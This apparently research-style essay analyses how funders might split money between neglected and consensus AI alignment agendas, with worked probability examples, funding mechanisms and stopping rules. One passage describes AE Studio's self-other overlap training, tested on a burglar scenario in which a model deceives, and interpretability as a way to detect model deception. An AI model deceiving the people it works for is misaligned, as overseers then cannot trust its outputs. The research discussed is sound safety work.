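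Braun and Shlegeris disagreed about whether ambitious researchers had chosen good problems, not about the researchers' ability. A funder could agree with Braun that these researchers were brave and talented, and with Shlegeris that many of them should have worked on something else.

### Two attempts to back neglected ideas

AE Studio's strategy is to pursue neglected approaches. The company first used profits from its consulting business to develop brain-computer interfaces, which it hoped would make people better at solving problems such as alignment. As its staff came to expect powerful AI sooner, it began working directly on alignment and looked for neglected agendas that seemed creative and plausible.

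In a 2024 survey of roughly a hundred alignment researchers, most doubted that existing research adequately covered the plausible approaches. This supports the view that the field had gaps, but the respondents may not have agreed on what was missing. The survey also did not measure how able the people working in those gaps were.

The best-known result of the strategy is a method called self-other overlap. AE Studio's researchers trained language models so that their internal activity on a sentence about themselves became more like their activity on a similar sentence about someone else. They reasoned that a model that represents other people much as it represents itself would have less basis for deceiving them. In one test, a burglar wanted to know which room held a valuable object. After the training, one small model pointed to the wrong room about 17 percent of the time, down from about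 74 percent. This was a promising early result, but the short burglar scenarios are very different from situations in which a capable system has its own reasons to deceive.

Refine, an incubator that Adam Shimi ran at the London company Conjecture in 2022, chose a small group of newcomers and gave them time and support to develop research agendas that differed radically from existing ones. After the first group finished, Shimi judged that the programme had helped the participants think about alignment but had not done well at producing such agendas. Conjecture did not plan another round.

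Refine was too small and short to show that incubators cannot work, since a few months is very little time to build a research agenda. But it suggests that a funder cannot count on original agendas from selecting unconventional people. We can't learn from either project whether unpopular agendas attract able researchers on their own, because AE Studio hired its staff and Shimi chose Refine's participants.

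### How interpretability became popular

Mechanistic interpretability had a handful of researchers in about 2020 and hundreds by 2025. It appealed to early researchers because, if they could read a network's internal computations, they might be able to tell whether a system was deceiving them without relying on what it wrote.

A major obstacle is that a single unit in a network often responds to many unrelated things. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, tries to break the network's activity down into simpler features. If *x* is the list of numbers that describes the activity at one point in the network, the tool looks for features *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, with strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, such that

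*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a place name or a request for illegal advice. But an accurate reconstruction with recognisable features may still leave out what matters for safety.

Doubts about mechanistic interpretability were public well before its growth slowed. In a December 2023 discussion, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argued that researchers could not yet explain much of what models do and that the work was far from useful. They acknowledged that a young field can become useful gradually, and counted recent results with sparse autoencoders in its favour.

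The field attracted people anyway, for reasons that had little to do with unpopularity. In a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that students need advisers, funders need grant recipients, and "there is free pizza". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge in interest misguided and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Some researchers who had studied language models for years complained that the newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and kept rediscovering existing methods.

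In 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders had performed disappointingly on practical tasks, and gave them lower priority. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, explained the team's broader change of direction. The team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and planned to judge its progress by experiment. Nanda was one of the best-known pioneers of the earlier agenda, so the change was more striking than criticism from outsiders would have been.

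*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the new approach could leave the field with neither understanding nor useful tools. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and they must now compete on practical tests with simpler methods that don't use the model's internals. The projects that do well on these tests will survive, but they may not be the ones that improve understanding. This is close to Wentworth's story about Bob, except that the DeepMind team tried the ambitious version for years before changing course, rather than quickly retreating from a hard problem.

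Neural networks became popular after they had solved problems that people cared about, while interpretability drew hundreds of researchers before it had achieved its main aim. Its popularity was therefore a poor sign of success. It probably also changed who joined, since someone who chose the subject in 2024 could expect mentors, jobs and grants that the first few researchers could not. Comparing the two groups' records from before they joined would be a good test of the talent claim, but nobody seems to have done this.

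### The missing measurements of ability

No measurement appears to show that researchers working on neglected alignment agendas are unusually able or unusually weak. Estimates of staff numbers and project lists do not record ability, and grant records show only whom funders chose to support.

Data on individual careers come closer to answering the question. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 people who completed training fellowships, over 200 of them from MATS. The dataset could help show how many alumni stay in AI safety and how their academic backgrounds relate to the fellowships they took. But these questions were still open when it appeared, and a degree in computer science or policy is weak evidence of someone's ability.

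Application records would be more useful. MATS and similar programmes receive applications for popular and neglected agendas in the same year, often from people at the same career stage. A researcher could compare the applicants' earlier grades, publications and scores on any test they all took. The comparison should include rejected applicants, because a mentor with a popular agenda has more applicants to choose from and might end up with abler students even if the typical applicant were less able.

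Even perfect measurements would leave a lot of doubt about very small agendas. The field has several dozen of them, so a few would probably look exceptional by luck, and their supporters would have a strong incentive to tell funders.

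## Choosing a portfolio of alignment agendas

Funders have to choose among alignment agendas now, although nobody has measured how able each agenda's researchers are. They mainly need to estimate where the next grant would most increase the chance that at least one sufficient approach works. This depends only partly on an agenda's own prospects, because a second approach adds nothing to that chance if it works only when the first one does.

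### How correlation changes the value of a grant

Suppose a consensus agenda, which the main laboratories and funders already back heavily, has a 30 percent chance of working, and one more grant would raise that by 1 percentage point. A neglected agenda's chance is still close to zero, but the same grant would raise it by 1.5 points.

| When the neglected agenda would work | Points a grant to it adds to the chance that at least one works |
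|---|---|
| Only where the consensus agenda fails | 1.5 |
| Independently of the consensus agenda | 1.05 |
| Only where the consensus agenda also works | 0 |

The middle figure is 70 percent of 1.5, because the consensus agenda fails 70 percent of the time. The neglected agenda is therefore the better use of the grant only if at least two-thirds of its extra successes would come where the consensus agenda fails. If the two agendas' outcomes are independent, the share is 70 percent, which barely meets that condition. If the consensus agenda had a 40 percent chance of working, the middle figure would be 0.9, and the consensus agenda would be the better choice.

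Agendas with very different methods can still fail for the same reason. For example, both may be useless unless AI companies adopt the results. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the companies will. If the consensus agenda has a 30 percent chance of success overall, it must have a 60 percent chance when the results are adopted. Likewise, a grant that adds 1.5 points to the neglected agenda's overall chance must add 3 points in that case. Even if the research itself is independent, the grant then raises the chance that at least one agenda succeeds by only 0.6 points (half of 40 percent of 3). A funder should therefore list what could make each agenda fail, instead of judging independence by how different the methods look.

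The calculation also assumes that one successful approach is enough. Developers might instead need two, such as a way to train good behaviour and a way to check that the training worked. If these have independent chances of 30 and 10 percent, the chance that both succeed is 3 percent. Adding 1 percentage point to the first raises this to 3.1 percent, while adding 1.5 percentage points to the second raises it to 3.45 percent. So a funder who expects safety to depend on several partial methods has a stronger reason to support the one least likely to succeed, provided it is necessary.

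The field's largest funder describes its choices in similar terms. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that it tries to move money until an extra dollar does about as much good in one area as in another. It is spreading its bets on AI and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. But the letter adds that many of the funder's best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far better than its usual standard, and became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or helped create an organisation. Comparing existing proposals would miss such grants, just as it would miss programmes that need a minimum size in Kitcher's model.

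The letter's main example from AI safety is MATS. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant, of $250,000, to the student side project that became MATS. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This was clearly a good grant, but it appears in the letter because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence for the strategy as a whole.

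### What money does to selection

A funder who backs a small agenda because its members are able may change who joins it. The programme in the earlier example has 13 members, 4 of them highly able, in a field where 10 percent of researchers are highly able. Suppose a large grant pays for 100 recruits, 10 of whom are highly able. The programme then has 14 highly able members, but their share falls from 31 to 12 percent.

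Researchers who join a programme once it is funded could easily be more ordinary than its founders. While a programme has no money, people join mainly because they care about the subject. Good salaries also attract people who would accept any similar job. But money could attract better researchers if able people had stayed away because they had the most to lose, since a secure post would remove a bigger obstacle for them than for anyone else.

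Low pay may no longer deter many people from working on alignment. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for potential founders of AI safety organisations, calls low pay "usually a solvable problem" and encourages budgets that can compete for top talent. Joining a programme that pays this well shows little about a person's commitment, so the funder has to judge commitment in some other way.

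Talent concentration matters most when a funder cannot tell which members are highly able. If the funder picked five members at random for long-term support, it would get on average about 1.5 highly able people before the expansion and 0.6 after it. Concentration also matters when newcomers need a lot of teaching. If each of the 100 recruits needed an hour a week with one of the 4 original able members, those 4 would each spend 25 hours a week on supervision. With only 8 recruits, they would each spend 2 hours a week, and about 23 percent of all members would be highly able.

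The number of researchers matters more when people can work separately and anyone can check the results. A hundred people looking for ways to make a model misbehave will probably find more than thirteen would, and the funder doesn't need to know in advance which of them are able. Mathematical agendas fall in between. It is often easy to check a proof but hard to decide what is worth proving, so a theory group might benefit from having many people write proofs and only a few choose the problems.

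### Unexplored ground and shared failures

The best argument for neglected agendas is that most popular methods might stop working at the same point, and this argument applies regardless of who works on them. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* argues that, with anything like today's alignment theory, an unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Its author therefore looks for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply to systems far more capable than people. Anyone who shares this view will see little value in another method that works only on current models, however well it works.

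*Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (Currie, 2019) argues more broadly for exploration. It distinguishes "cold" searches, in which researchers methodically examine ideas close to what they already believe, from "hot" searches, in which they jump to distant ones. Most of science rewards cold searches, because grants favour predictable work and jobs are scarce. Some ideas are also "reputation traps", a term Currie borrows from the philosopher Huw Price, which means that even considering them with an open mind can damage a scientist's reputation.

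Cold searches are often the best strategy, but Currie thinks they are poorly suited to studying existential risk. The worst risks from new technology have no precedent. They involve many interacting systems, so it is hard to study any part alone. Researchers also don't know which dangers they have failed to think of, so they cannot be sure they are looking in the right area.

Only some alignment research fits this description. Researchers can test a current model's behaviour thousands of times and compare methods directly, so a cold search is reasonable for that work. They cannot yet run such tests on a system much more capable than its overseers. Currie's argument is therefore stronger for agendas about future systems than for neglected agendas in general.

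Currie's account, like Solomon's account of continental drift, implies that a community of cautious researchers can explore widely as long as they have very different starting points. A funder could therefore get a varied portfolio by supporting careful researchers from several disciplines, without finding rare individualists. Currie also concedes that this definition of creativity does not clearly distinguish creative search from chaotic search. Someone who tries distant ideas at random would count as creative under it.

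### Agendas that deserve to be neglected

Many agendas are unpopular because informed people looked at them and found them weak. Unpopularity is stronger evidence against an agenda when more people have judged it independently. Suppose 10 percent of new agendas are promising, and that a funder supports 60 percent of the promising ones it considers and 20 percent of the rest. An agenda that no funder has considered has a 10 percent chance of being promising, which falls to about 5 percent after one rejection and about 1 percent after three independent rejections. If the second and third funders simply copied the first, the chance is still about 5 percent.

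A research agenda can also be neglected for reasons unrelated to its quality. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker explains that good organisations may still need money, for instance because they want other donors besides Coefficient Giving or are waiting for someone with time to assess them. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of projects, says that independent researchers and early projects often fall below the large funders' thresholds or outside their networks. A funder should find out why an agenda is neglected before treating the neglect as an opportunity or a warning.

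Weak feedback is a harder problem. Coefficient Giving warns founders that they will have little evidence of whether their work is succeeding, in a field where experts disagree about basic assumptions. A popular agenda at least has many people looking for its mistakes. Members of a small group with no clear tests can stay hopeful for decades, as Chew did with the S-matrix.

Neglected agendas may also take people away from work that helps now, which was part of Shlegeris's complaint about interpretability. How much is lost depends on where the recruits come from. In the example with independent agendas, suppose that each grant pays for one researcher. Recruiting someone from outside the field to the neglected agenda adds 1.05 points, while moving someone there from the consensus agenda adds only 0.05, because the consensus agenda loses 1 point. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, its call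 for founders of AI safety organisations, says "top talent is the bottleneck to progress". If that is right, funders should consider what each recruit would otherwise do at least as carefully as they compare budgets. A mathematician who has never worked on AI safety could be a much better recruit for a neglected agenda than an equally able member of a company's safety team.

### Where the comparison with science breaks down

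Researchers working on continental drift and neural networks could wait decades for better instruments, but alignment researchers may have to finish before AI companies build systems too powerful to correct. Suppose a neglected agenda needs ten years and a funder thinks there is a 40 percent chance of having that long. The agenda's 1.05 points in the example then fall to 0.42, while a consensus agenda that produces usable results within a year keeps almost all of its 1 point. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) arriving within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across shorter and longer timelines. A funder could likewise give slow agendas a fixed share of its money, based on how likely it thinks long timelines are.

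An alignment method protects nobody unless the developers of powerful systems use it. Plate tectonics, by contrast, was true whether or not geologists accepted it, and they could accept it one at a time. A small theory group with no contacts at those developers could solve its problem and still have no effect. So a funder should ask early how much a method would slow development or make it more expensive, and may need to pay someone to turn the theory into something engineers can try.

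Failed research is usually harmless, but some alignment research could make AI more capable or give developers false confidence. Funders can accept frequent failure much more readily than a small chance of serious harm. This matters for those who imitate venture capital. *Our grantmaking process* compares one fund's approach to that of a firm that invests in many startups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed. An investor in a startup can normally lose only the money invested, but a safety grant can also undermine other research. If a grant added 1.05 points through its own agenda but reduced the value of the other agendas by 0.2 points by bringing forward dangerous systems, its net value would be 0.85, less than the consensus grant's.

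Finally, alignment has few funders. The 2026 forecasts in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving, though the forecasts are rough and may count some money twice. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world work in AI safety grantmaking. When so few people make the decisions, one mistaken judgement can leave an agenda with no support.

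Major funders could also lose money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people with relevant knowledge how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose most of their value within two years. One respondent reported that the AI model Claude put the chance at 10 percent, but said their own guess would have been higher. Anthropic has since listed its shares, so donors who hold them can sell more easily, but Chen suspects that several major funders still depend heavily on AI investments. One of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might also slow AI development and make the funding less urgent. Even so, small groups could break up before anyone knew whether that was true. Funders could protect them by paying for several years in advance.

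### When AI systems do much of the research

AI systems can already do many of the tasks that research groups used to need more people for. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists superhuman abilities such as searching huge amounts of information and making formally verified deductions. King thinks humans are still better at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable. If that is right, ideas and judgement are becoming scarcer than research labour.

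Suppose a theoretical project takes 100 weeks, with 20 spent choosing the problem and judging the results and 80 spent on proofs and calculations. If AI systems make the proofs and calculations ten times as fast, the project takes 28 weeks, and choosing and judging take up 71 percent of that time. A researcher who could choose and judge twice as fast would then save 36 percent of the total time, up from 10 percent. Good judgement also becomes more valuable because a bad choice of problem could waste the work of thousands of AI systems.

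This should help small theoretical agendas. Three people with a good idea might achieve what once took thirty, so an agenda would be less likely to fail because it was too small to get started. It would also reach saturation with fewer people. A funder would then have more reason to find the few researchers with the best judgement, and less to pay for a hundred recruits. Resolution's plan to use AI systems for part of its theoretical work is a large bet on this idea.

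AI systems help most where someone can check their work, so an agenda with precisely stated theorems should gain more than one whose researchers are still arguing about what to define. If funders reward speed, researchers may move towards problems that AI systems can solve, including unimportant ones. Evaluation could also become a bottleneck, since a few dozen grantmakers would have many more results to assess.

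Talent may also become less important. If AI systems learn to choose problems as well as the best researchers do, an agenda's access to computing power will matter more than the ability of its human members. Progress has been so fast that funders should not assume King's assessment will hold for long. But humans would still have to decide how far to trust an AI system's judgement about alignment, because it might make the same mistakes that the research is meant to find.

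Some funders already provide computing power as well as money. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for research on models that anyone can download. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, office space and computing power, and favours projects that make AI central to their work. Philanthropists could also pay for AI labour directly, which Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) discusses as an option during a period of very rapid AI progress. A good use of that money would be having AI systems explore dozens of neglected agendas for a few weeks before anyone builds a career on them.

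### Whom each kind of funding favours

| Way of giving | People it tends to favour | Best use for a neglected agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Support for people | Those with strong records or references | Letting able researchers change direction |
| Open call | Those whose ideas fit the call and who write good proposals | Finding people the funder doesn't know |
| Regranting | Those known to the people who hold the budgets | Small, quick first tests |
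| Incubator | Those willing to start something new | Turning an idea into a working group |
| Prize | Those who can afford to work before being paid | Problems with a clear, checkable answer |
| Large founding grant | Established leaders who can recruit | Agendas that need many people at once |

A funder who trusts a researcher's ability more than any current theory would naturally fund people, as HHMI does in biomedicine. But Garg notes that fellowship projects for newcomers to alignment usually follow a senior researcher's agenda. Fellowships therefore reach a neglected agenda only if one of its few senior members has time to mentor. Funders could add some fellowships that let students choose a subject first and then look for a mentor.

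Open calls can reach people a funder doesn't already know, but their wording matters. In 2025 Coefficient Giving published a detailed call listing the technical research it wanted. According to its annual letter, this helped raise its technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. By May 2026 it had closed the call so that staff could spend more time identifying gaps and finding founders to fill them. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes fellows helping with this work by writing reports on how important, neglected and tractable possible projects are.

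Looking for founders in this way can fill a gap that no applicant has noticed, but only if the funder notices it. Coefficient Giving's letter warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. A modest open call helps guard against this because it can bring in ideas that nobody at the funder would have thought of. The application form should be short, because the time applicants spend on it adds up. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, gives the example of a one-year fellowship with 300 applicants who each spend a day applying, which adds up to more working time than the fellowship pays for.

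Regranting, in which a funder gives other people budgets to distribute, suits much smaller sums. According to the funder bulletin, Manifund, which uses this method, made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025, or roughly $26,000 each. Coefficient Giving's average grant was about $1.8 million. If regrantors have different friends and opinions, a researcher needs to convince only one of them. But Young (2026) worries in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field may be returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022 without having learned from its mistakes.

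Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened in 2026, tries to make such judgements easier to compare. It pays evaluators 2 percent of the money donors allocate to them, and lets them recommend any organisation, even one that has not applied. Donors can see records of evaluators' work before deciding whom to trust. This payment could tempt evaluators to please donors with familiar choices, though a good long-term record should also bring them more money.

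Incubators favour people who want to start organisations. Coefficient Giving wants founders who are ambitious, move quickly and can build excellent teams. These qualities may be rare among people who are good at slow theoretical work. Refine's results also suggest that encouraging newcomers to be original isn't enough. The advice to founders sensibly recommends that some people pitch a new team inside an existing organisation. A theorist with a promising idea might do even better with an experienced manager and no responsibility for leading a team.

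Prizes work best when the funder can describe a solution in advance. They would suit a well-defined conjecture, but not an agenda whose researchers are still looking for the right question. Competitions with several rounds share some of this weakness. Bak-Coleman criticises the Laude Institute's Moonshots programme, which gives eight teams $250,000 each and six months to develop their projects before they compete for $10 million over several years. The first-round payment lets teams take part without savings, but the six-month limit favours ideas that quickly produce a good demonstration.

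A large founding grant, like the $160 million to Resolution, can pay for enough people and computing power to get past the minimum size at once, but it makes a lot of money depend on the judgement of a few leaders. The same money could fund 80 grants of $2 million, which makes more sense if nobody knows which direction is right. The single grant makes more sense if the agenda needs scale and the leader is exceptional.

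### Stages and stopping rules

Funders can avoid some of these choices by starting small and adding money as they learn more. Project Tailwind offers $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million for 18 to 36 months, and then $20 million to $200 million or more. Grantees can apply for the next stage whenever they are ready.

Testing agendas before developing them can save a lot of money. Suppose a funder considers 20 neglected agendas, of which 2 are promising, and that each costs $1 million to test and $10 million to develop. Suppose also that 80 percent of the promising agendas and 20 percent of the others pass the test.

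| Plan | Average number of promising agendas developed | Total cost | Cost per promising agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop all 20 without testing | 2 | $200 million | $100 million |
| Develop those that pass | 1.6 | $72 million | $45 million |
| Same, but a hurried test passes only 40 percent of promising agendas | 0.8 | $64 million | $80 million |

The hurried test loses more than half of the savings per promising agenda. The length of the first stage should therefore depend on how soon an agenda could produce informative results. An experimental method might need six months, and a theory group might need two years. By then, the theory group should be credited with progress if it has solved a special case or clearly proved that an obvious approach fails.

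Before each stage, the funder and the researchers should write down what they expect to learn and which results would end the agenda. They should stop if the agenda's central assumption fails a fair test, or if the group repeatedly explains away missed goals without making new predictions, as the later steady-state cosmologists did. The funder should also stop if another agenda covers the same kinds of failure for less money. The agenda's popularity, whether low or growing, should not affect the decision.

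The same rules should apply to consensus agendas, which funders can renew without asking what the next hundred people would add. Google DeepMind's interpretability team showed that researchers can make such a renewal decision about their own popular agenda. A grantmaker who has championed an agenda for years may find this difficult, so someone else should make at least one of the renewal decisions.

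Funders should also be able to end an agenda without ending support for the researchers working on it. Researchers who fear losing their income have a strong reason to hide bad results. Currie notes that experiments with scientific incentives put individual livelihoods at risk, and suggests safety nets. Paying a year's salary to anyone who shows convincingly that their own agenda cannot work would cost much less than funding the agenda for several more years. It would also free an honest and experienced researcher to work on something else.

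### Records that would test the talent claim

Funders could collect most of the missing evidence about talent during their ordinary work by keeping application records like those MATS could provide. The records should cover people who turned down an offer as well as those the funder rejected. Funders should also ask every applicant to do the same short task, such as finding the flaw in an argument, and whoever marks it shouldn't know the applicants' agendas.

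The funder should also note how popular each agenda was on the day of each application, for example by its share of the field's staff. Otherwise, people will later remember the successful agendas as more neglected than they were. Recording each applicant's other job offers and expected salary would help show what they gave up and whether higher pay changed who applied. The funder should then follow all applicants for several years, including those who leave the field.

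Several funders should use the same questions so that, with applicants' consent, they can combine the answers for the smallest agendas. They should also publish in advance how they will define "highly able" and "neglected". If abler applicants preferred consensus agendas, a funder could still support a neglected agenda that was likely to succeed where the others failed, but recruiting for it would be harder.
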